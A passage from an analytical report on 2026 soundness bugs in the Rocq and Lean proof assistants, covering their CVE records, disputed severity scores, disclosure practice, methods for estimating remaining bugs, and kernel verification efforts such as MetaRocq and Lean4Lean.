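| 2026-72703 | Rocq | 21682 | Tristan Stérin | 8.20 until 9.2.0 | 6.8 | 9.2.0 |
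| 2026-72704 | Rocq | 22024 | Yann Leray | Up to and including 9.2.0 | 6.8 | Proposed, not merged |
| 2026-72705 | Rocq | 21683 | Tristan Stérin | Before 9.2.0 | 6.8 | 9.2.0 |
| 2026-72711 | Lean | 14484 | Patrick Hulin | Before 4.32.2 | 6.8 | 4.32.2 |
| 2026-72714 | Rocq | 22287 | Gaëtan Gilbert | Up to and including 9.2.0 | 6.8 | None |
| 2026-72844 | Lean | 14576 | Ramana Kumar | Before 4.32.2 | 6.8 | 4.32.2 |
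| 2020-37268 | Rocq | Entry in Rocq's list of critical bugs | Jason Gross | 8.11 to 9.2.0 | 6.8 | None |

Brossard's name appears next to the finder's on all seven records. VulnCheck doesn't explain what each person did, but in his August advisory Brossard took credit only for an independent demonstration. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), a page from a vulnerability tracker, links to a similar demonstration in Brossard's GitHub account, as do the tracker's pages for four of the Rocq bugs. He was therefore probably credited for demonstrating the bugs rather than finding them.

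The last entry in the table is the oldest. It is one of the two omissions from the assumption report that the 8.20.0 edition of Rocq's list already recorded as unfixed, and Gross had reported it years earlier. *CVE-2020-37268* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, cites that list as a source. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-37268* (2026), VulnCheck reserved the number on 19 August 2026. The 2020 presumably refers to the year the bug became public.

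The seven CVE records cover only a small part of the soundness bugs that people found in 2026. They include two of the eight soundness fixes that Lean listed in July and August, and two of Stérin's seven proofs of False in Rocq. They omit bug 14807, although it threatened careful users more than issue 14484 did. Both nanoda and the official kernel accepted the false proof that used bug 14807.

### The severity scores

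The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which a formula turns the scorer's answers to a fixed set of questions into a number. VulnCheck gave the same answers for all seven bugs. The attacker's file has to be on the victim's computer, the attack is easy and needs no special privileges, and the victim has to do something ordinary, such as building a project. The attack damages integrity, meaning that the software gives a wrong result, but does not affect secrecy or availability. Under CVSS 4.0, these answers give a score of 6.8, or medium.

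Brossard had used version 3.1 and arrived at 7.1, which counts as high. OpenCVE's copy of the Parameter Inline record (the 2020 number) has exactly the same version 3.1 answers as his advisory, but a score of 6.3. The published formula, without one negligible term, shows which is right:

```
impact         = 7.52 x (0.56 - 0.029)               = 3.99
exploitability = 8.22 x 0.55 x 0.77 x 0.85 x 0.62    = 1.83
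score          = 1.08 x (3.99 + 1.83)                = 6.29
```

Under the rules, this rounds up to 6.3, so Brossard's score of 7.1 doesn't follow from his own answers. His advisory, too, should have rated the bug medium.

Brossard's claim that the damage spreads beyond Lean to other systems that rely on its proofs is debatable. Without it, the formula gives 5.5. In VulnCheck's Parameter Inline record, the version 3.1 answers agree with Brossard, but the version 4.0 answers give no effect on other systems.

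A score that is the same for every bug can't help anyone decide which to deal with first. It doesn't distinguish a bug that needs hostile code inside Lean's process from one that needs only an ordinary Rocq file, or a proof that coqchk rejects from one it might accept. NVD had not added its own score to the Parameter Inline record.

Other measures from computer security suit soundness bugs even less well. OffSeq estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody will exploit the opaque-definition bug within 30 days, and adds that its sensors have detected no attack traffic. But such sensors would not detect a false proof submitted to a competition. vuln.today's *Lean4* lists the Collatz bug under "Information Disclosure", although the record explicitly rules out any loss of secrecy.

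### Where the records and the projects' notes disagree

In his advisory, Brossard said that no stable release contained the fix and told users to install a nightly build. But Lean dates version 4.32.2, which has the fix, to 28 July, five days before he wrote. He also called 4.31.0 the latest stable release at the time of the Collatz "disproof", but The Lean Language Reference dates version 4.32.1 to three days before the "disproof", on 22 July. Unless the files became available later than the release notes suggest, he was using an outdated list of versions. VulnCheck's record has the correct version.

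The record for issue 14484 seems to list the wrong fixed version. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration* gives 4.32.2, and OffSeq repeats this, but Lean's notes place the fix in 4.32.1. The mistake does little harm, because anyone still on 4.32.1 needs 4.32.2 for the Collatz bug anyway.

The record for the Collatz bug appears to combine two bugs from two programs. Its title and first sentence say that Lean's kernel didn't compare the record type named in an expression with the type of the value the expression reads from. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that bug was in nanoda, and Lean's kernel instead failed to check the whole argument containing the bad expression. The record also describes this missing check. In his advisory, Brossard took nanoda's acceptance of the proof as a sign that independent rechecking was not enough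 against this flaw, and didn't mention nanoda's separate bug.

VulnCheck's record improves on the advisory's account of the root cause. Brossard had included the hash collision in the root cause, but the record states that the collision was only a technique for reaching the flaw.

The two Rocq records that list 9.2.0 as the fixed version agree with Rocq's changelog. For Parameter Inline, VulnCheck's advisory lists no earliest affected version, while HOL, a company that sells security software for AI agents and is unrelated to higher-order logic, lists 8.11. HOL's copy of the record was changed on 26 October, so somebody may have added 8.11 then.

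Automatic processing introduced further errors. The OSV database, which programs use to look up vulnerable packages, marks every Rocq version up to 9.2.0 as affected in its entry *CVE-2026-72704* (2026). But the entry's list of individual versions contains only some early development versions, two release candidates and 9.2.0. It omits ordinary releases such as 8.20.0 and 9.1, probably because OSV derived the list from the project's version history. A program that checks only this list would report Rocq 9.1 as unaffected.

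### Red Hat, Fedora and Rocq 9.3.0

The CVE system spreads information quickly. According to OSV, two of the Rocq records were published at 20:08 UTC on 24 August. By 20:21, an automatic importer at the Linux company Red Hat had created its own entries, including *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026). National cybersecurity agencies also copied the records, including Spain's INCIBE in *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) and Croatia's CERT.hr in *CVE-2026-72844*.

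At 20:52 the same evening, Vasilev (2026), in *CVE-2026-72705 rocq*, opened a ticket for Fedora, the community distribution that Red Hat sponsors. These tickets carry a warning that Red Hat creates them on a best-effort basis and that the package maintainer must check whether the flaw affects the package. Fedora 45 users received Rocq 9.3.0 six weeks later, on 6 October, and Fedora 44 users received it on 7 October. The Fedora 45 update contained more than 200 packages, most of which could not have been related to these bugs, so it looks more like a routine rebuild than a response to the CVE.

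Fedora closed the ticket for CVE-2026-72714 with the same update. Vasilev (2026), in *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, had copied the official description, which says that no fix is available. The record predates the final release of 9.3.0, so the developers may have fixed the bug since then. The ticket may also have been closed only because a newer version arrived. On 21 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) still listed no fixed version, and neither did the tracker's page for CVE-2026-72704.

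The phrase "through 9.2.0" covers the versions VulnCheck knew to be affected, but it doesn't mean that 9.3.0 is safe. In August, 9.2.0 was the latest stable release, and gares (2026) had announced a 9.3 release candidate on the Rocq forum only a month before. Software that compares version numbers will still treat 9.3.0 as safe.

In late October, messages about the bugs appeared again on oss-security, the list where the series had begun. OffSeq's pages link to five consecutive messages from 26 October, one each for 72711, 72703, 72704, 72705 and 72714. The Parameter Inline record also gained a link to the list's archive. For the two bugs that Rocq had fixed in March, the messages came almost seven months after the release that fixed them.

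### Whether a soundness bug is a vulnerability

Brossard bases his case on people who receive proofs from strangers or use proofs as official evidence. A Lean project may depend on packages written by strangers, and building the project runs their metaprograms. One hostile package could make Lean accept a false theorem, which he compares to a software supply chain attack.

Brossard also cites Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products. He notes that its highest level, EAL7, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation matches the specification. Standards for aircraft and car software also accept formal proofs. If a developer had produced such proofs with a faulty version of Lean, an evaluator could not rely on them until someone had rechecked them with a repaired kernel. This argument is hypothetical, since Brossard names no product certified with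 Lean. It is less so for Rocq (formerly Coq), because the French cybersecurity agency has published rules for using it in this kind of certification.

Lean's developers argued the opposite in their notes on issue 14484. They said a metaprogram in the kernel's process already has "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gives an attacker nothing new. VulnCheck's record partly counters this argument. The false proof goes through the ordinary checked route without using the functions known for bypassing the kernel, so a reviewer who searches the source for those functions won't find them. But trusting hostile code after such a search is unsafe even without this bug.

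How far each argument reaches depends on what an attacker needs:

| Bug | What the author of a false proof needs | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|
| 14484 (Lean) | A metaprogram in the kernel's process | Comparator users |
| 14576 (Lean) | A metaprogram to build the proof, which then survives export | People who also run an up-to-date nanoda |
| 21682 and 21683 (Rocq) | Ordinary definitions | Users of 9.2.0 or later |
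| 22024 (Rocq) | Ordinary definitions and two axioms that are consistent with Rocq's logic | People who accept no axioms |
| 22287 (Rocq) | An unsafe option somewhere in the source | People who search the source for such options |
| Parameter Inline (Rocq) | An unsafe option somewhere in the source | People who run coqchk |

The argument that an attacker could use cruder methods applies fully only to issue 14484. It fails for the Collatz bug, because that bug's false proof also gets past comparator, and Lean's developers don't claim otherwise. Brossard's advisory makes his case look weaker than it was, because it doesn't mention comparator and describes the attack as the work of a program inside Lean's process.

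The argument does not apply to issues 21682 and 21683. A stranger could send a plain Rocq file that exploits either bug, and a user with an affected version would have no reason to distrust the result. The two issues are also the clearest examples of bugs that matter for certification. The French rules forbid options that turn off the universe checks, so an evaluator who enforces them would exclude issue 22287 and the Parameter Inline bug, but the rules do not protect against a mistake in the guard checker.

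Parameter Inline is a "vulnerability" in a narrower sense, because the fault is that a report doesn't disclose an unsafe option. This matters a great deal to someone who receives a proof and reads only the report, but very little to whoever wrote the proof, since they know which options they used.

### Public and private reports

In ordinary computer security, people who find a vulnerability usually tell the developers privately and publish once a fix is available. People who find soundness bugs mostly report them in public. Lean doesn't seem to have announced a security policy since Brossard's complaint, so its users still have no official way to report these bugs privately.

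Public reports have worked well when developers responded quickly. After Trail of Bits reported the text-slicing bug, a developer proposed a fix for the memory error within about 90 minutes. Trail of Bits published the joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 9 September, when the full fix was available in a release candidate. The stable version, 4.34.0, is dated 14 September, so the published contradiction still worked on most users' computers for five days.

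Public disclosure is also less risky for soundness bugs than for bugs in most software. Users can recheck a suspicious proof after an update, as Brossard advises, but they can't undo the theft of a database. Rechecking helps little if somebody has already paid a prize for the proof or shipped a product that relies on it. Private reporting would be most useful for bugs like the Collatz one, which defeat the tools that competitions use to check entries.

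When VulnCheck published the CVE records, Rocq's developers had a proposed fix for issue 22024 but none for issue 22287. Both issues were already public on GitHub, so delaying the records would have kept little secret. Publishing them brought the descriptions to a much wider audience and warned users, though there was no new version to install for 22287.

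## Estimating how many soundness bugs remain

People could estimate the number of undiscovered soundness bugs with methods similar to those biologists use for fish populations and epidemiologists use for unrecorded infections. The existing records for Rocq, Lean and Agda aren't good enough for any of these methods to give a reliable figure, but the problems are fairly specific, and better records could fix some of them.

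### Multiplying a rate by a latent period

If ten customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop contains 10 x 1/2 = 5 customers on average. The same arithmetic works for bugs, which enter the code when a developer makes a mistake and leave it once somebody has found them:

```
latent bugs = bugs introduced per year x mean latent period in years
```

Nobody knows how many soundness bugs Rocq's developers introduce each year, so one has to use the number found each year instead. The two numbers agree in the long run only if the stock of hidden bugs is neither growing nor shrinking. With the often-quoted rate of one a year, and the average of six years for the datable bugs on Coq's list, Rocq would contain about six hidden soundness bugs at any time. Other figures from the same list give very different answers:

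| Bugs found per year | Mean latent period | Hidden bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the often-quoted rate) | 2 years (without the four bugs from one change in 2006) | 2 |
| 1 | 6 years (all eight datable bugs) | 6 |
| 2.5 (the whole list) | 6 years | 15 |
| 5 (versions 8.10 to 8.20) | 6 years | 30 |

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin's agents produced seven proofs of False in Rocq in about three days. That is more than the estimate of six soundness bugs in the whole system, although some of the proofs may exploit the same fault, since a single repair dealt with at least two of them. The result fits an estimate of 15 or 30 better, but it is only weak evidence for either.

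The latent period is the weaker of the two inputs, because it is known only for bugs that somebody has found. Suppose that every January developers introduce two bugs, an easy one that people find after a year and a hard one that takes them 30 years. After ten years the record shows one find a year, with a latent period of one year, so the formula gives 1 x 1 = 1 hidden bug. The code actually contains 11, the ten hard ones and the latest easy one. Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They have statistical methods for correcting it, but they also know how many such patients there are, whereas nobody knows how many bugs are still hidden.

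Even for known bugs, the dates are incomplete. In December 2008, Bruno Barras corrected a wrong variable number in Coq's guard checker, and Coq's list gives only a probable origin for the mistake, version 5.10. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, date the first guard checker to 1994, in version 5.10.2, so the mistake had probably been there for about 14 years, longer than any of the eight datable bugs. Including it would raise their average from six years to almost seven.

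Another problem is that the rate mostly measures how hard people are looking. Seven proofs of False in three days is a pace of about 850 a year. Multiplying that by six years gives an implausible total of more than 5,000 hidden bugs. The same formula would give zero for a year when nobody looked.

### Two searches of the same code

To estimate the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. They later take a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If a third of the second catch has marks, then the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. This is called capture–recapture, and for bugs it would need two teams that search the same code separately:

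```
N = n1 x n2 / m
```

Here N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers of bugs the two teams find, and m is the number both find. If one team finds 12 bugs, the other finds 10, and four are the same, the estimate is 12 x 10 / 4 = 30. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 - 4 = 18 different bugs, so about 12 remain. The estimate is unreliable with numbers this small. An overlap of three would give 40, and five would give 24.

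The method fails on the existing records because developers fix each bug as soon as they can, and then nobody can find it again. For example, Rocq 9.2.0 no longer contained issues 21682 and 21683, so a team that searched it could not have rediscovered them. The overlap between successive searches is therefore close to zero, and the formula gives an enormous total however few bugs are left.

Hunters also influence each other, which instead lowers the estimate. Stérin gave his agents lists of past bugs and tips from experts. A second team with the same tips would look in the same places and find many of the same bugs. If the two teams in the example had eight bugs in common instead of four, the estimate would fall to 15, although the code would be no safer. Both teams will also tend to find the easier bugs. Two teams that use the same language model, or different models trained on the same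 bug reports, may be so similar that the second adds very little information.

One event in Lean's record looks like a recapture. Jeremy Chen reported that nanoda did not check the name of a record type, and Ramana Kumar's Collatz "disproof" relied on the same mistake. But according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar can't rule out that his model had been exposed to Chen's report, in which case the two finds count as a single discovery.

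A proper experiment would need two teams with different models and separately written tips. Both would search the same frozen version of the checker and keep their results to themselves until they had finished. Somebody would then have to decide which scripts exploit the same fault, which can be difficult. Known bugs would also stay unfixed during the experiment, but this would matter little if each hunt took only three days, as Stérin's did. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published for any proof assistant.

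### Falling yields

Biologists can also fish the same stretch of river several times with equal effort, without putting anything back. As the fish get scarcer, each catch is smaller than the one before, and the rate of decline indicates how many there were at the start. This is the removal method. It suits bugs better than capture–recapture does, because developers really do remove what people find. If the first two searches find c1 and c2 bugs, the estimate is

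```
N = c1 x c1 / (c1 - c2)
```

Suppose the first search finds 12 bugs and the second finds six. The second found half as many, so each search apparently finds half of the bugs that are left. There were therefore 12² / (12 − 6) = 24 bugs at the start, and six remain.

The calculation assumes equal effort in each search and no new bugs in between. Coq's list meets neither condition. Its developers fixed 23 bugs before version 8.10 and 26 in versions 8.10 to 8.20, so the formula gives 529 / -3, or about -176 bugs. The yield rose because a few developers were searching harder and had new code to search. Lean's fixes of summer 2026 are also unsuitable, because outsiders don't know how many hours those searches took.

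New features keep introducing soundness bugs, as Coq's primitive projections did. According to Coq's list, a change that Matthieu Sozeau made on 6 May 2014 left a gap in the guard checker, which checks that recursive functions terminate. If a record field holds a function, a user can read the field and apply the function to further arguments, and the guard checker didn't examine those arguments. On 10 September, another change allowed records with primitive projections to be recursive, again without the necessary update to the guard checker. Both bugs reached users in version 8.5, and the developers fixed them in 2016. A search in early 2014 could not have found either bug, so comparing it with an equally thorough search in 2015 would have made the earlier search seem less thorough than it was.

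A single long hunt that kept the same model and tips throughout, and recorded when each bug was found, would come closest to a fair series. Suppose four of Stérin's seven proofs had turned up on the first day, two on the second and one on the third. The yield would be halving daily, and if that continued, the total would be about eight, with one bug left. If the daily counts had been two, two and three, the yield would not be falling and the search would have barely begun.

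Even such a series would only estimate the number of bugs that this model could find with these tips. The same hunt found no proof of False in Lean's official kernel, so the removal method would have estimated that it had no bugs. Other people found several only months later.

### Why raw counts can't rank proof assistants

Coq's list has 49 fixed bugs under its main heading, Lean's developers listed eight soundness fixes in July and August 2026, and the release notes for Agda 2.9.0 list 21 consistency issues. These figures don't measure the same thing, so Lean's lower count doesn't show that it is the safest of the three.

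People disagree about what to count as a soundness bug. Coq's list includes memory errors and omissions from the assumption report. Agda's developers can remove a group of contradictions from the count by forbidding a feature under `--safe`. Isabelle's developers couldn't agree on whether a contradiction from circular definitions was a bug in the prover.

The systems also differ in what the trusted code has to do. Rocq's guard checker has about 1,000 lines of OCaml, according to Tan and Forster, which makes it larger than the whole kernel of HOL Light. Neither HOL Light nor Lean has a guard checker in its kernel. Comparing bugs per line wouldn't be fair either, because a line that handles universe levels is much easier to get wrong than a line that copies a list.

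The number of people looking is just as important. Carneiro writes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 kept most of this kernel but added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, which introduced soundness bugs. These features probably explain part of the difference, but people stopped developing Lean 3 before language models could search a kernel for bugs, so its clean record may be partly because nobody looked hard enough.

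A project that keeps a careful list of its soundness bugs will look worse than one that doesn't. For example, someone comparing Rocq with Isabelle can consult a file that gives finders and version numbers for Rocq's bugs, but has to rely on mailing list arguments for Isabelle's.

According to Lean Kernel Arena, its results are meaningfully comparable only within one round of testing, because the checkers, the tests and the version of Lean all change between rounds. Within a round, the checkers all run on the same tests, but no common test exists for Rocq, Lean, Agda and Isabelle, whose logics are too different for them to read each other's proofs directly.

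### What a proof about a checker can rule out

Searching for bugs can establish only a minimum number of bugs in a checker. An upper limit requires a proof that the checker, or part of it, follows the rules of its logic. Two projects are attempting this for the kernels with the most recorded bugs. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, describes Rocq's logic inside Rocq and includes a verified type checker. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean describes Lean's logic inside Lean and includes the checker lean4lean.

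| | MetaRocq | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Evaluation preserves types; the type checker accepts exactly what the rules allow | Basic properties of the typing rules; some functions of the checker follow these rules |
| Assumed or still unproved | Evaluation always ends; the guard checker has certain basic properties | Some further properties of the typing rules |
| Missing | A verified guard checker; template polymorphism and one rule for comparing functions (in 2024) | A full theory of inductive types |

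MetaRocq's results almost amount to a proof that Rocq is consistent. Tan and Forster explain how the argument would go:

1. Suppose that somebody has a proof of False. Evaluate it until there is nothing left to compute.
2. The result is still a proof of False, because evaluation preserves types.
3. A fully evaluated member of an inductive type starts with one of the type's constructors.
4. False has no constructors, so the proof can't exist.

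MetaRocq contains proofs of steps 2 and 3, but step 1 requires every evaluation to end, which MetaRocq assumes as an axiom. By Gödel's theorem, Rocq cannot prove this axiom in full if Rocq is consistent. MetaRocq's theorems also assume that the guard checker has certain basic properties, and nobody has proved that Rocq's guard checker has them.

Issues 21682 and 21683 let users write definitions whose evaluation never ends, so step 1 failed. MetaRocq's theorems were still correct, but they assume that evaluation ends, which was false for the versions of Rocq that people were using. Related bugs are common. Nine of the 49 fixed bugs on Coq's list involve the guard checker or template polymorphism, as do four of the five inconsistencies fixed in version 9.1. According to Carneiro, MetaCoq also couldn't check Coq's own standard library in 2024, because it lacked template polymorphism and the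 rule for comparing functions.

The guard checker is hard to verify because nobody has written down exactly what it should accept. Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first version, and several others then changed it, according to Tan and Forster:

| Year | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Christine Paulin-Mohring | First version |
| 2012 | Pierre Boutillier | Accepts more definitions |
| 2014 | Maxime Dénès | Accepts fewer, to avoid the conflict with propositional extensionality |
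| 2022 | Hugo Herbelin | Accepts fewer, so that evaluation ends in whatever order one does it |
| 2024 | Hugo Herbelin | Accepts more nested recursive functions |

Herbelin's 2024 change probably introduced issue 21682. The change concerned uniform parameters of inner recursive functions, and the bug was a mistake in recognising those parameters. VulnCheck dates the bug to version 8.20, from the same year.

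Tan and Forster have rewritten the guard checker in Rocq, using MetaRocq. A faithful copy repeats the original's mistakes, but people can prove theorems about it. Next, they want to extract an exact rule from the code and prove that a checker follows it. Later, they hope to translate Rocq's rule into a simpler one. Anyone who doubted Rocq would then only have to believe that definitions accepted by the simpler rule always terminate.

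Lean4Lean can't use the same argument for consistency, because evaluation in Lean's logic doesn't always end. Carneiro gives a short example, based on work by Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand, of a proof that unfolds forever. His consistency proof doesn't depend on evaluation ending. It interprets each type as a set and False as the empty set, and since the empty set has no members, False has no proofs. To handle endless evaluation in the checker, he sets a limit of 1,000 nested calls, after which it reports an error. The limit was high enough for all of mathlib. A limit that is too low can only make the checker reject a valid proof.

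The verification has been slow. In 2024 Carneiro found a mistake in his own earlier proof that an expression has essentially only one type, and he downgraded the theorem to a conjecture. He didn't need the theorem for the consistency proof, but he needs some form of it to prove the checker correct. In mid-2025 he reported that proofs about the kernel's functions had yet to begin properly. By the time of his 2026 paper, he had proved several representative functions correct, and the work had exposed a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which has since been fixed.

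Lean4lean's resemblance to the official kernel makes it a weak independent check on that kernel, but a useful target for verification. When a proof about a lean4lean function fails, there is a good chance that the official kernel has the same fault.

The largest gap is in the theory of inductive types. Lean4lean can check them, but Carneiro hasn't yet worked out in full which new equations a valid definition may add to the logic, and he calls this "a known gap". The Collatz bug arose in this area. So in both projects, people found some of the worst bugs of 2026 in the unverified part, partly because people verify the difficult features last.

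The consistency proof for Lean also still exists only on paper, and it covers a logic that lacks some of the features Lean 4 added. The abstract for *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, a POPL talk in January 2026, describes the theory behind Lean as "not yet completely understood".

### From consistency to true theorems

A consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent after adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false. So knowing that Lean's logic is consistent is not quite enough to believe what people prove with it.

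*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) narrows this gap for statements about the natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, which include the twin prime conjecture and much of everyday mathematics. Lean's logic proves such a statement exactly when ZFC with axioms for infinitely many inaccessible cardinals proves it. A mathematician who accepts these axioms should therefore accept a valid Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The result doesn't cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

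Bresolin and Mamino checked in Lean that Lean's logic proves everything the set theory proves about numbers. Trust in Lean depends on the converse, for which they rely on Carneiro's interpretation of types as sets, which nobody has formalised. They suggest that someone could formalise it in Isabelle's version of set theory, which would let people translate Lean proofs into set theory and check them with a program that shares no code with Lean. Their theorem assumes that the kernel applies the logic's rules correctly, so the theorem gives no reason to expect fewer programming mistakes.

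### Theorems that depended on a bug

Most users care more about whether their theorems are safe than about how many bugs remain. A theorem is lost only if its proof depends on a faulty step that has no correct replacement.

One accepted proof in MetaRocq depended on a hole in Rocq's guard checker. The release notes for MetaRocq's Rocq 9.0.1 version list several fixes that became necessary after corrections to the checker, including one by Yann Leray described as "Fix the proof using a hole in the guard checker". Apparently nobody noticed the problem until Rocq's developers made the checker stricter. Leray could fix the proof, so the theorem presumably survived. Still, the people who wrote the proof know Rocq's logic about as well as anyone, and they seem to have relied on the hole by accident, which makes this case a stronger reason for caution than any of the deliberate proofs of False.

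Repairing a proof assistant can also make existing theorems trustworthy. When Coq's developers made the guard checker stricter in 2014, it stopped conflicting with the axiom in the set library. Any older proof that used the axiom and passed the stricter check became trustworthy without anyone rewriting it.

According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), it "seems highly unlikely" that a soundness bug in Coq would cause harm in CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proof Coq has checked. The programmers would have to trigger the bug by mistake, in code that looked innocent to readers, and the bug would have to hide an error in one of the compiler's optimizations that was rare enough to escape testing. CompCert's proofs also avoid some of the riskier parts of Coq. They don't switch off the guard checker, they call the virtual machine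 directly in only a few places, and they never call the native compiler directly, though a tactic might do so.

The argument depends on the programmers being honest, which Monniaux and Boulmé explicitly assume. It is also stronger for compilers than for pure mathematics, because people can run a compiler on test programs, but many theorems have no consequences that anyone could test.

For large libraries, the evidence is more direct. Both nanoda and lean4lean have checked all of mathlib. If a mathlib proof had depended on a bug found only in the official kernel, these checkers should have rejected it. A proof could still depend on a bug shared by all three, but an honest author would be unlikely to hit such a bug.

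Each repair also tests existing theorems, because proofs that relied on the bug should fail when users recompile their libraries with the new version, as MetaRocq's did. Counting these failures would measure the harm to existing theorems far better than any estimate of hidden bugs. Nobody seems to keep such a count, and proofs can also fail after an update for many other reasons, so cases like MetaRocq's are easy to miss in the release notes of individual projects.
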